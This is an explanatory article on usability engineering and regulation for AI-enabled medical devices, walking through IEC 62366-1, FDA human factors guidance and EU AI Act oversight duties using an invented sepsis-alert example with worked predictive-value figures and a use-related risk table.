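# Usability engineering for AI outputs: helping users interpret, override and interrupt automated recommendations

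## What usability engineering is and how an AI output changes the user's task

Usability engineering, or human factors engineering, applies knowledge of people's behaviour, abilities and limits to the design of products so that they can be used safely. For medical devices it is a documented process. A manufacturer works out who will use a device and where, looks for mistakes those users could make, changes the design to address them, and tests the result with users. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical and electronic technology, set out this process in IEC 62366-1. The current text consists of IEC's *Medical devices* (2015) and an amendment, IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), which addressed 22 inaccuracies but did not fundamentally change the process.

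The standard predates most AI in hospitals, and the problem it addresses is older still. A medical device can work exactly as its engineers intended and still harm a patient because someone misreads a display or presses the wrong key. *Guidance on applying human factors and usability engineering to medical devices* (2021), from the UK regulator MHRA, lists infusion pumps, ventilators, defibrillators and auto-injectors as products with recognised design problems of this sort, which can lead to overdoses, wrong therapy or dangerous delay.

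Here, the user interface means everything through which user and device interact, including screens, controls, alarms, labelling, manuals and training. A misleading sentence in the instructions is therefore an interface defect, just as a badly placed button is. IEC 62366-1 covers usability only where it affects safety, so a screen that irritates users without endangering anyone is outside its scope.

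### Correct use, use error and abnormal use

An infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate, can illustrate the three basic terms. Suppose a doctor prescribes 10 millilitres an hour.

- **Correct use:** the nurse enters 10 and the pump runs at 10.
- **Use error:** the nurse means to enter 10.0, presses the stiff decimal key too lightly, and starts the pump at 100 without noticing.
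- **Abnormal use:** the nurse has read and understood the warning against silencing the pump's alarm permanently, and disables the speaker anyway to get a quiet night.

A use error is a user's action, or failure to act, that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. IEC's notes to the definition add that the user may be unaware of the error and that being unable to complete a task counts as one. Under the same notes, departing from the instructions counts only if it changes what the device does, and a device malfunction does not count.

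IEC defines normal use as operation according to the instructions or, where there are none, to accepted practice, and it includes both correct use and use error. Even a tenfold overdose can fall under normal use, because mistakes are part of ordinary operation and the manufacturer has to design for them. IEC adds that use errors can often indicate a flaw in the interface, so investigators should examine the stiff decimal key before they blame the nurse.

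Abnormal use is a deliberate violation of normal use that is also beyond any further reasonable control the manufacturer could build into the interface. The usability engineering process can identify such acts, but it does not assess or reduce their risks, and the manufacturer must still consider controls outside the interface. Conscious disregard of safety information counts as abnormal use, but a manufacturer cannot print "always verify this result" on the screen of an AI product and then class every unverified result as a deliberate violation. A nurse who has stopped noticing that line after seeing it forty times in a shift has not consciously disregarded it, so her failure to verify the result is a use error.

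### The process in order

The work starts with the **use specification**, the manufacturer's description of how the device is meant to be used. IEC requires it to state the medical indication, the patient population, the part of the body or tissue involved, the profile of the users, the environment and the operating principle. The 2020 amendment added social conditions to the attributes of an environment, such as stress, shift length, and whether the place is calm or chaotic. MHRA also wants manufacturers to record how often people will use the device and how far their training fades between uses. For the pump, a specification that describes a night nurse who has six pumps to watch and last had training a year ago helps designers much more than one that reads "nurses in hospitals".

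The manufacturer then uses this description to identify the **interface features that could affect safety** and the use errors each could lead to. On the pump, these features would include the decimal key, the units on the display and the alarm.

The next step is to identify **known use problems**. IEC requires a list of known or foreseeable hazards, and MHRA advises looking for them in complaints and incident reports about the manufacturer's own earlier products and competitors' products, including public databases of adverse events. Interviews with users and observation on the ward can reveal problems that have not yet hurt a patient and so are not in any database.

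The manufacturer then turns these findings into **hazard-related use scenarios**. A use scenario is a specific sequence of tasks by a specific user in a specific environment, together with the device's response. It is hazard-related if it could lead to harm. The scenario needs enough detail for the manufacturer to design against it and later act it out in a test, such as "A nurse changes the rate while moving a patient between wards, the decimal point does not register, and the pump delivers ten times the dose" rather than just "Wrong rate entered". A task in such a scenario is a critical task if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm.

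The **user interface specification** sets out the design meant to prevent these errors. Among the available controls, IEC ranks inherently safe design first, protective measures in the device or its manufacture second, and safety information and training last. A pump that accepts only whole numbers is inherently safe design, because there is no decimal point to lose. A pump that refuses an unusually high rate until a second nurse confirms it has a protective measure. A "check the decimal point" sticker is safety information, and the manufacturer has to show that the intended users can perceive and understand it in the intended environment, and that it supports correct use.

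During development, the manufacturer carries out **formative evaluation**, testing with users to find and fix problems. The tests are usually small and repeated, and expert reviews and walk-throughs can supplement them. The aim is to expose unpredicted weaknesses and use errors, so a test that finds nothing may have been a poor test.

**Summative evaluation** is the final test with users, done to obtain objective evidence that people can use the finished interface safely. The manufacturer selects the scenarios in advance, either all the hazard-related ones or a subset chosen chiefly by the severity of the possible harm, and must record the reasons for the choice. After the test, it must identify every use error and difficulty, including each "close call" in which a user almost errs but recovers in time. If an error or difficulty could lead to a hazardous situation, IEC requires the manufacturer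 to find the root cause. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the manufacturer must change the design and test it with users again.

The steps have a logical order, but manufacturers may repeat or reorder them. Manufacturers keep the records in a usability engineering file, which assessors inspect to check compliance. MHRA warns that a statement of compliance with the standard is not enough without supporting evidence.

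### How the process feeds risk management

IEC 62366-1 relies throughout on ISO 14971, the general standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risk of each, controls the unacceptable risks, and continues monitoring after the product is on sale. According to IEC, manufacturers use risk management to decide which risks are acceptable and usability engineering to design an interface that makes harmful use errors less likely.

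Usability engineering and ISO 14971 risk management each use information from the other. The user-related part of the ISO 14971 hazard list comes from the safety-related interface features and the known use problems. The risk analysis then assigns a severity to each possible harm, which helps determine which scenarios to include in the summative evaluation. That evaluation provides evidence on whether the remaining use-related risk is acceptable. If users make an error that nobody foresaw, it is added to the risk analysis.

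A risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability, but IEC says it knows of no validated technique for predicting how likely a person is to commit a use error. Manufacturers therefore rank tasks mainly by severity, and MHRA's guidance likewise has them score use errors by the severity of the harm. A manufacturer that follows the whole process may presume that the device's usability is acceptable for safety until objective evidence, for instance from monitoring after release, shows otherwise.

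### What an AI output adds

The nurse with the pump can compare the number on the display with the number on the prescription. If they differ, anyone who looks can see that something is wrong. An AI output such as "This patient is likely to develop sepsis" is a claim about the patient, so the user's task changes from operating a device to judging a claim. The claim will sometimes be false even when the software runs exactly as its developers intended, and the screen often shows no reason that the user could check.

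A wrong output fits awkwardly into the vocabulary above. It is not a use error, since the user has not done anything yet, and it may not be a malfunction if the manufacturer stated that a certain share of outputs would be wrong. The user's response to it can be a use error, depending on the use specification. Suppose a doctor starts antibiotics solely because of a false sepsis alert. If the manufacturer specified the alert as a prompt to examine the patient, the doctor has committed a use error by skipping the examination. If the manufacturer specified it as an instruction to treat, the doctor has used the device correctly, and the harm comes from the design. The 2020 amendment requires manufacturers to define correct use for each hazard-related scenario in a final usability test, which for an AI device includes what a competent user should do when the output is wrong but does not look wrong.

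An AI output can lead users into two kinds of error. **Over-reliance** is accepting an output that should have been rejected, and **under-reliance** is rejecting or ignoring one that should have been accepted. Automation bias, the tendency to adopt automated recommendations uncritically, produces over-reliance. Both terms describe single decisions, so the same doctor can make both errors in one morning. Designing against one error can increase the other, because a warning that makes users more suspicious of wrong outputs may also make them more suspicious of correct ones. Experimenters can count both errors by showing users a mixture of right and wrong outputs.

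A team led by Stephen Gilbert in Dresden examined how well existing rules address such problems. According to EKFZ for Digital Health's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices*, a summary of the team's *NEJM AI* paper, current approval requirements cover them only in part. The team identified seven risks, which include automation bias, too much or too little trust, misreading of opaque outputs, loss of users' own skills, and "indication creep", the gradual use of a system beyond its original scope. The analysis draws on standards, regulatory guidance, the scientific literature and discussions with experts. It is a reasonable guide to which risks to check for, but it does not measure how often they occur. IEC's own guidance on AI devices, a planned Part 3 of the standard, is a committee draft, which DIN's *Medical devices* lists with a start date of August 2026.

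AI also changes the problem of estimating the probability of harm. A patient is usually harmed only if the AI system is wrong and the user follows it. A manufacturer can measure how often the system is wrong by running it on cases with known answers, but how often users will follow it when it is wrong is as hard to predict as any other use error.

### Systems that advise and systems that act

A system that advises, such as a sepsis alert on a clinician's screen, leaves the next step to a person. A system that acts carries out the step itself, as when an automated insulin pump changes the dose in response to a glucose reading. If the user does nothing, a recommendation goes unused, whether it was right or wrong, but an automated action goes ahead.

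The controls a user needs depend on whether the system advises or acts. When it advises, the main control is the **override**, which lets the user reject, change or reverse a particular output. When it acts, the user also needs **interruption**, which halts the system while it is acting and must leave it in a **safe state**, where it causes no unacceptable harm. Cutting the power may not achieve this, since a patient who depends on a drug infusion can be harmed when it stops. Some designs fall in between, such as a system that acts after thirty seconds unless someone objects. CEN's *Medical devices* (2026), the European standards body's draft guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, therefore has an annex on levels of autonomy.

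### A running example: the sepsis alert

The following example and its numbers are invented. A hospital installs an AI system that monitors ward patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system only advises clinicians, using alerts to prompt them to assess a patient. It covers 1,000 patients, of whom 60 develop sepsis and 940 do not.

**Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the condition for whom the system gives an alert. Here it is 80%, so the system catches 48 of the 60 and misses 12. **Specificity** is the share of patients without the condition for whom the system gives no alert. Here it is 85%, so the system correctly gives no alert for 799 of the 940 and gives false alerts for the other 141.

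| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 48 | 141 | 189 |
| Silence | 12 | 799 | 811 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity both start from the patient's true condition, which is exactly what the clinician does not know. What the clinician has is an alert, and the useful question is how likely it is to be correct. The answer is the **positive predictive value**, the share of positive outputs that are correct:

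positive predictive value = true alerts ÷ all alerts = 48 ÷ (48 + 141) = 48 ÷ 189 ≈ 25%

Three in four alerts are false, although the system correctly classifies 80% of patients with sepsis and 85% of those without. This is because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by almost sixteen to one, so the 15% who are wrongly flagged outnumber all the patients who have sepsis. On a ward where sepsis was rarer, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield a lower positive predictive value.

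The alert is still informative. The chance of sepsis is 6% among all patients, about 25% among those with an alert, and about 1.5% (12 in 811) among those without one. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how informative the system is. It correctly classifies 847 of 1,000 patients, whereas a useless system that never gave an alert would correctly classify 940.

Over-reliance here can mean treating one of the 141 patients with false alerts without examining them, or taking the absence of an alert as reassurance about one of the 12 missed patients and overlooking the signs at the bedside. Under-reliance means dismissing one of the 48 true alerts. This habit is easy to fall into because a clinician who dismissed every alert unread would be right about 75% of the time, but all 48 of those patients would then go without the assessment that the alert was meant to prompt.

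## Which standards and laws apply, and what evidence they ask for

The company that makes the sepsis alert must comply with a few laws, which require in general terms that people can use a device safely. A much larger body of standards and guidance describes the analyses and tests that regulators expect as proof. A company can depart from the standards and guidance without breaking the law, but it then has to persuade the regulator some other way that people can use its device safely.

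### The standards and their legal force

IEC 62366-1:2015, as amended in 2020, is still the current usability standard and has no requirements specific to AI. IEC intends to cover AI in IEC TS 62366-3, which was proposed in 2025 and was a committee draft in August 2026. National committees comment at that stage and the text can still change, so companies cannot yet treat it as settled practice.

ISO/TS 24971-2 is the corresponding guidance for risk management, and CEN's 2026 version is a draft. The guidance keeps the ISO 14971 process and adds hazards typical of machine learning, such as training data that do not represent the intended patients, performance that drifts after release, and users who trust the output too much. These hazards can combine. If a model performs badly on a kind of patient who was rare in its training data, and nothing on the screen warns the clinician that the current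 patient is one of them, the manufacturer has a usability problem as well as a data problem.

Standards are voluntary unless a law adopts them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and since February 2026 its Quality Management System Regulation has incorporated the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, a standard for quality management in device companies. ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to include usability requirements among the inputs to a design, so they have a legal duty to consider usability but can largely choose how. At a briefing for manufacturers, transcribed in FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the FDA engineer Andrea Fiala explained that no device is by definition either exempt from human factors work or required to undergo it.

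### Whether the alert is a medical device at all

US device law applies to the sepsis alert only if the alert is a medical device. Congress has excluded some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps clinicians decide, from that definition. The exclusion is binding law, in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A law firm's note, Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, goes through the criteria. To qualify, software must meet all four:

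1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from devices that test samples such as blood, or patterns and signals that other equipment picks up from the patient.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables them to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

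Criterion 4 is close to a usability requirement because it depends on what a clinician can learn from the product. FDA explains how it interprets the criteria in non-binding guidance, last revised in final form on 6 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products*, FDA looks at whether the clinician can understand the basis of the recommendation, regardless of whether AI produced it.

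The revision loosened the guidance in several ways. FDA used to treat most software for time-critical decisions as failing criterion 3. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* explains that FDA now weighs urgency under criterion 4, because it reasons that clinicians without time to consider other information are more prone to automation bias. FDA also asks for less explanation of how the software works, requiring only a summary sufficient for the intended clinician to understand the basis of the recommendation. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that when only one option is clinically appropriate, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules merely because the software offers a single recommendation.

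The sepsis alert is probably still a device. Under criterion 1, a nurse's periodic blood pressure readings do not generally count as a "pattern", but a continuous feed from a bedside monitor might. Under criterion 3, a warning that a particular patient is likely to have a particular disease looks like a specific diagnostic output, which does not qualify as a recommendation. The alert is weakest on criterion 4. If it shows only a name and a warning, the clinician has no reasons to review and, because sepsis is urgent, little time to look for them elsewhere.

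A version that listed the readings behind each alert would have a better case, but it would still not show how a complex model had weighed them. Even a clinician who could review the basis for an alert may not do so at four in the morning.

### FDA's decision points and submission categories

If the alert is a device that needs FDA's permission, the company has to send FDA a marketing submission. On 29 May 2026, after drafts in 2016 and 2022, FDA finalized guidance on how much human factors information the submission should include. FDA expects companies to follow it in submissions received from 1 August 2026. The guidance does not bind FDA or the public, however, and a company may choose another approach that satisfies the law (Federal Register, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions*, 2026).

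The guidance is built around a flowchart. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, take manufacturers through its four decision points:

- At point A, the manufacturer asks whether the product is a modification of an existing device. It may also answer yes for a new device if the interface is the same as, or similar to, that of one of its own marketed devices and it is reusing the earlier human factors information. A yes leads to point B and a no leads straight to point C.
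- At point B, it asks whether anything has changed in the user interface, the intended users, the intended uses, the environment, the training or the labelling. If nothing has, the submission falls into category 1. Otherwise the manufacturer goes on to point C.
- At point C, it asks whether a new device has any critical tasks, or whether a modification adds critical tasks or affects existing ones. A no puts the submission in category 2, and a yes leads to point D.
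- At point D, it decides whether FDA should see data from human factors validation, FDA's name for summative evaluation. It considers how the interface has performed in past use, how complex it is, and whether the existing risk controls are adequate. A no means category 2 and a yes means category 3.

| Category | What the submission contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | A conclusion and a high-level summary, with a statement of why the change does not affect human factors |
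| 2 | The same conclusion and summary; descriptions of the users, uses, environments, training and interface; known use problems; and the reasons for not submitting validation data |
| 3 | The conclusion, summary, descriptions and known use problems, plus the preliminary analyses, the use-related risk analysis, the critical tasks and the results of human factors validation |

In two of FDA's examples, a manufacturer changes the same implanted infusion pump. In the first, it enlarges the drug reservoir and updates the labelling to match. The manufacturer answers yes at point B but no at point C, because doctors program the pump exactly as before, so the submission is category 2. In the second, it replaces the doctor's monochrome programmer with a colour touchscreen. That submission is category 3, because the change affects critical tasks on a complex interface with a history of use errors.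 A new single-use lancet for pricking the skin also has critical tasks, but its submission is category 2 at point D because the interface is simple and similar products have been on sale for many years.

The 2022 draft had no point D, so any yes at point C led directly to category 3. In her commentary *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, welcomes the flexibility but expects disagreements over it. She asks, for example, whether a long record of safe use could excuse a complex interface from testing. In her experience, FDA's reviewers expect to see human factors results, so she advises companies to have them ready even when the guidance suggests leaving them out.

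The categories determine what a company sends to FDA but not what it tests. In the FDA transcript, Fiala answers yes when asked whether a category 1 device has to meet the same standard of validation testing as a similar category 3 device. A company that submits a two-paragraph summary may still need to keep a full study on file in case an inspector asks for it.

Suppose the company behind the sepsis alert sells no similar product. It answers no at point A and skips point B. At point C it needs a use-related risk analysis, which lists each task with its possible errors and harms. Responding to an alert is a critical task, because a clinician who dismisses a true alert may delay treatment of a life-threatening condition.

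Category 3 is the safer choice at point D. The argument made for the lancet would be weak here, even though the interface is one line of text and a button and hospital staff have used on-screen alerts for years. FDA includes monitoring among the features of a complex interface, and Anthony Maiorana, who leads its human factors team, said at the briefing that AI keeps shifting what "complex" means. FDA also considers validation data likely to be necessary for device types with known use errors, so any record of staff ignoring similar alerts would count against the company. Although the text is short and easy to read, staff must still decide whether to believe it, which is the difficult part of the task.

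### A new algorithm behind an unchanged screen

In FDA's example of category 1, a manufacturer already sells AI software that marks possible lesions on the video during an endoscopy of the gut. The manufacturer changes the algorithm's ability to detect lesions but not the interface. It answers yes at point A and no at point B, and submits a short statement. Fiala and Maiorana provide sample wording, in which the manufacturer declares that the interface, labelling, training, users, uses and environments are unchanged and that no additional risk controls are necessary.

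The reasoning holds for physically using the software, since a doctor who could see and understand the old marker can see and understand the new one. The reasoning is less convincing for reliance, because how much a user should trust the outputs depends on how often they are right.

In the sepsis example, about 25% of alerts are correct at the original specificity of 85%. If an update raised specificity to 95% and changed nothing else, false alerts would fall from 141 to 47, and about half of all alerts would be correct. The screen would look the same, so clinicians who had learned to doubt the old version would be likely to under-rely on the new one.

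An improvement to the software can also encourage over-reliance. In an invented example, the old endoscopy software marks 800 of 1,000 lesions and the doctor finds 80% of the other 200, so together they overlook 40. The new version marks 950. If the doctor searches as carefully as before, they overlook only 10. If he trusts the software so much that he stops searching unmarked areas, they overlook 50, which is 10 more than before the update. The update causes net harm only if the doctor misses more than 40 of the 50 unmarked lesions, which would take a severe loss of vigilance. A milder loss would reduce the benefit, and inspecting the interface would not reveal it.

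FDA's binding rule for this type of device lists false positives and false negatives "due to user overreliance on the device" as a risk to health, and names labelling and a usability assessment as the measures against it (Federal Register, 2023). In the assessment, manufacturers must show that the intended users can use the device safely and correctly. Specific regulations therefore do require human factors work for some device types, which qualifies Fiala's statement that FDA does not require it of any device by definition.

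The rule also complicates point B. The labelling must contain summaries of the clinical performance testing, with confidence intervals, and of how the algorithm performs alone. If the new algorithm performs differently and the manufacturer retests it, those summaries should normally change. The manufacturer would answer yes at point B, because its labelling had changed, and go on to point C. FDA's example reaches category 1 only because FDA stipulates that the labelling stays the same.

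Category 1 limits only the human factors part of the submission. The rule separately requires clinical performance testing under the expected conditions of use, and if doctors use the new version in that testing, the results may show whether their reliance on it has changed. A manufacturer that wants to use category 1 should therefore have such results. A manufacturer that has tested the new algorithm only on recorded video, with no doctor involved, has no evidence on whether doctors rely on it appropriately.

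### FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) addresses such problems more directly. FDA issued it as a draft on 7 January 2025, and it still appears to be one. An FDA agenda from February 2026 listed it among the guidance still to be made final, along with the human factors guidance, which came out in May. On 2 October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI was again among FDA's guidance priorities, this time for fiscal 2027. Companies can use the draft to see what FDA's reviewers are thinking about, but even a final version would contain only recommendations.

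In the draft, FDA asks the manufacturer to show what information users receive, when they receive it and how it appears. The manufacturer can do this with screenshots, a written sequence of user actions, a video or sample reports covering a range of results. It should also describe who interprets the output, how the output fits into clinical work, and how much the device automates compared with current practice. If a hospital can adjust the alert threshold, the submission should explain who may change it and how users can tell which setting is active. This matters for the sepsis alert because a lower threshold catches more patients with sepsis but also produces more false alerts.

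FDA asks for labelling that explains what the output means and how to use it, and that gives the known limitations and the device's performance overall and in important subgroups. Its examples of suitable measures include sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value. The draft's sample summary, for an invented product that screens heart traces for "Disease X", gives a positive predictive value of 56%, based on data in which 20% of patients had the disease. At a clinic where only 2% had it, the same sensitivity of 87% and specificity of 83% would yield a positive predictive value of about 9%, so a clinician there who relied on the label's 56% would trust positive results far too much.

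Under the draft, FDA may also want evidence of how well the human and the device perform together, as well as evidence on the model alone, where a human interprets the output. For medical images, this usually means a reader study, in which the intended users assess cases with and without the device. Even if the device has no critical tasks, the manufacturer may need to evaluate usability to support its risk controls, and should then show that users can find the information and apply it in real clinical decisions. FDA notes that its general human factors guidance concentrates on serious harm, whereas an AI manufacturer may have to address any risk from misinterpretation.

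FDA warns in its draft that a poorly designed visualisation of a model's reasoning can significantly mislead users, and that disclosing a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. It also mentions that appropriate transparency information can more than double people's willingness to use a device. That finding is not evidence of safety, because a clinician who is more willing to use the sepsis alert may follow more of the 141 false alerts along with the 48 true ones.

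### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Two binding regulations apply in the European Union. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce, as far as possible, the risks of use error that arise from a device's ergonomic features and the environment of use, and to take account of users' knowledge, experience and training. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets out the human oversight required for high-risk AI systems, and it mentions automation bias and a stop button, which the Medical Device Regulation does not.

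A medical device that is an AI system, or that contains one as a safety component, is high-risk if an independent assessor, known as a notified body, must check it before sale. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls into a class that needs this check, so the sepsis alert would be high-risk. Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply such a system in a way that enables the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

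- (a) understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions;
- (c) interpret its output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools and methods are available;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
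- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Points (a) to (d) matter most for the sepsis alert, and point (e) for an automated insulin pump. The Act requires the provider to enable human oversight but sets no threshold for it, such as a share of false alerts that clinicians must catch. Point (b), awareness of automation bias, is especially hard to demonstrate, because a clinician can be aware of the bias and still follow a false alert. A signed training record is therefore weak evidence, and the manufacturer needs to test what people do with wrong outputs.

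MDCG 2025-6, which the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board published in June 2025, explains how the two regulations apply together. A manufacturer can keep a single set of technical documentation for both regulations and build the AI Act's requirements into its existing quality system. The usability engineering file is a good place for much of the evidence under (a) to (e). MDCG 2025-6 is guidance, so a manufacturer that follows it still has to satisfy the regulations themselves.

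None of the Article 14 duties applies to medical devices yet. Under the original Act, they would have applied from 2 August 2027. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the 2026 Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for systems that the Act lists by area of use, such as recruitment, and the later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices.

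The oversight rules for medical devices could change before then. Article 14 applies directly to high-risk products under the laws listed in Section A of Annex I, which included the Medical Device Regulation when the Act was adopted. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the regulation to Section B, where Article 14 does not apply directly. Oversight requirements would then reach medical devices only through rules made under the device legislation. A manufacturer should check the current text of Annex I before planning for 2028. The duty to reduce use error under the Medical Device Regulation already applies, whichever section the regulation is in.

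## Analysing how users could misread or misuse an AI output

Many use errors on a pump leave a visible trace, such as a wrong number on the display. A clinician who misreads an AI output, however, may still press every button correctly. To find these errors, the manufacturer's analyst has to work out what a clinician could wrongly believe as well as what they could wrongly do.

### Writing the use specification

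A use specification for the sepsis alert has to establish who reads the output, what else those people know about the patient, how long they have to decide, and who sets the alert threshold. An invented one might contain these entries:

- The system covers adults on general medical and surgical wards. It does not cover women who are pregnant or have recently given birth, because the training data included very few of them and their normal heart rate and white cell count are higher.
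- The ward nurse reads the alert first. She has eight patients, can reach the bedside within minutes, and knows how the patient looked an hour ago.
- The on-call doctor reads it next, usually on a phone and often from another floor. He may never have met the patient and has about two minutes before the next call.
- A committee of senior doctors chooses the threshold, and a member of the IT staff enters it.
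- After an alert, the nurse examines the patient within 15 minutes. Without an alert, routine observations continue exactly as before.

The last entry defines correct use, which is needed to judge whether a given response was an error. It also divides the work between staff and the system. In their 2026 *NEJM AI* paper, which EKFZ for Digital Health summarises, Rebecca Mathias and colleagues recommend making that division explicit.

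FDA's general guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), treats users as separate populations if they do different tasks or if their characteristics would affect how they use the device. By that test, the nurse, the doctor and the people who set the threshold are three populations. The nurse can check an alert by looking at the patient, but the doctor is on another floor and needs on-screen readings that the nurse could do without. FDA revised the guidance in August 2026. According to a consultancy's note, Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the revision updated the definitions but left FDA's core expectations unchanged.

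Analysts can easily forget the people who set the threshold, because those people may never see an alert. Suppose the committee lowers the threshold, raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% but reducing specificity from 85% to 70%. Among the 1,000 patients, the system now flags 54 of the 60 with sepsis instead of 48. False alerts double from 141 to 282, and the positive predictive value falls from 25% to 16%. The nurse sees the same message as before and may not know that it is now less likely to be correct.

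### Perceiving, understanding and acting

FDA models device use as a cycle. The user perceives information, interprets it, decides what to do and acts, and the device responds with feedback that the user can use in the next cycle. For each task, an analyst asks what could go wrong with the perception, the thinking and the physical action. FDA's example is a hand-held blood glucose meter. The user inserts a test strip, pricks a finger, applies the blood and waits, then reads the value, interprets it and decides what to do. With the sepsis alert, the device does almost everything before the reading, so nearly all the possible errors are in reading the output, interpreting it and deciding what to do.

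Suppose that the system gives a true alert for the patient in bed 12 at four in the morning. The nurse's response can fail in several ways.

A user may fail to **perceive** an alert because it appears in a patient record that nobody has open, or because it sounds like the other alarms on a noisy ward. They may also see the alert but associate it with the wrong patient.

The nurse may perceive the output but not **understand** it. She may take "likely to develop sepsis" to mean that the patient already has it, or take a high score to mean severe illness when it expresses only probability. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality research, points out that a model may estimate a high sepsis risk without giving a clear rationale, so the nurse has little to check her interpretation against. Emergo by UL concludes from FDA's draft guidance on AI devices that the maker of a sepsis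 tool should check that clinicians understand what triggered an alert.

The nurse may understand the alert and still fail to **act** correctly. She may dismiss it from habit, or decide to examine the patient but be called to an emergency in bed 3 first. The feedback can make this worse if the alert disappears when she acknowledges it, because the next nurse then cannot tell that nobody examined the patient.

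The absence of an alert needs a separate analysis because the user has nothing to perceive. The system may give no alert because the patient's risk is low, because it has missed sepsis, or because the readings stopped arriving an hour ago. All three look the same to the nurse unless the designer makes a failed data feed visible.

Errors at different stages need different remedies. *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems*, by the safety researchers Strigini and Gadala, discusses an example from IEC's guidance in which a user disregards a warning symbol and a portable device runs out of battery. IEC attributes the error to a symbol that was not noticeable enough, which implies that the designer should make it more prominent. Strigini and Gadala answer that the user may have noticed the symbol but learned from earlier warnings to ignore it. A more prominent symbol would not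 help with this "cry wolf" effect and could make it worse. A log of unanswered sepsis alerts would not show whether users had missed the alerts or ignored them, so the manufacturer has to observe and interview users to find the cause.

### A completed risk analysis for the sepsis alert

The use-related risk analysis brings these failures together. Fiala and Maiorana show FDA's format, in which each row lists one user task, its possible use error, the hazardous situation, the harm, its severity, the risk control and the method of testing that control. The manufacturer supplies its own severity scale, includes both critical and non-critical tasks, and updates the table as it discovers new risks. For a modified device, FDA has a comparative version that shows how the risks have changed. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, notes that FDA's critical tasks largely correspond to IEC's hazard-related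 use scenarios, so one analysis can cover much of what both require.

The table below is an invented example for the sepsis alert. It combines FDA's columns for the hazardous situation and the harm.

| User task | Possible use error | Harm | Severity | Critical task? | Risk controls | Test method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | Nurse does not see it | Treatment starts late | Death possible | Yes | Send it to a named nurse's phone; pass it to a colleague if unopened after 5 minutes | Simulated shift with noise and competing alarms |
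| Interpret the alert | Doctor reads a 25% chance of sepsis as certainty and treats without an examination | Severe reaction to unnecessary antibiotics; real illness missed | Serious | Yes | Show the probability and the readings behind it; offer no one-tap treatment order | Simulated false alert, then a question on how many alerts in 100 are correct |
| Interpret silence | Nurse reads no alert as "no sepsis" | Treatment starts late | Death possible | Yes | Use no "low risk" label; show clearly when data stop arriving | Simulated patient who deteriorates without an alert; simulated data failure |
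| Respond to the alert | Nurse dismisses a true alert | Treatment starts late | Death possible | Yes | Reduce false alerts; alert again if readings worsen | True alert after a long run of false ones |
| Check that the system covers the patient | Doctor acts on an alert for a woman who has just given birth | Unnecessary treatment; real cause missed | Serious | Yes | Withhold scores for excluded patients and show "not monitored" | Simulated excluded patients, one with an incomplete record |
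| Set the threshold | IT staff enter a value that suppresses many true alerts | Treatment starts late | Death possible | Yes | Limit the range; show expected true, false and missed alerts before saving | Staff set the threshold for a described ward |
| Record why an alert was dismissed | Nurse picks the wrong reason | None to this patient; poorer data for monitoring | Minor | No | Offer a short list of reasons | Observation during the other simulations |

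A risk control can create a new error. If the software withholds the score for a woman who has just given birth, a colleague may take the missing alert as reassurance, so the screen has to show "not monitored". FDA wants manufacturers to test controls partly to make sure they introduce no new hazards.

Showing nurses the 25% figure also carries a risk. Strigini and Gadala cite research in which people who knew how reliable a device was agreed with it about that often, which is called probability matching. If nurses followed one alert in four at random, they would examine only about 12 of the 48 patients with true alerts. The probability therefore has to appear alongside the instruction to examine every patient with an alert.

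The test for misreading 25% as certainty includes a direct question, which FDA calls a knowledge task, because observation can miss the error. A doctor who believes the alert is always right might still examine the patient out of habit, but that belief could cause harm on a busier night.

### Why severity decides which tasks are critical

The definition of a critical task does not include an estimate of how often users will fail. FDA, like IEC, considers the probability of a use error very hard to determine, and adds that many use errors are discovered only when people use the device in a simulation. Before then, a team cannot estimate the probability of errors it has not thought of.

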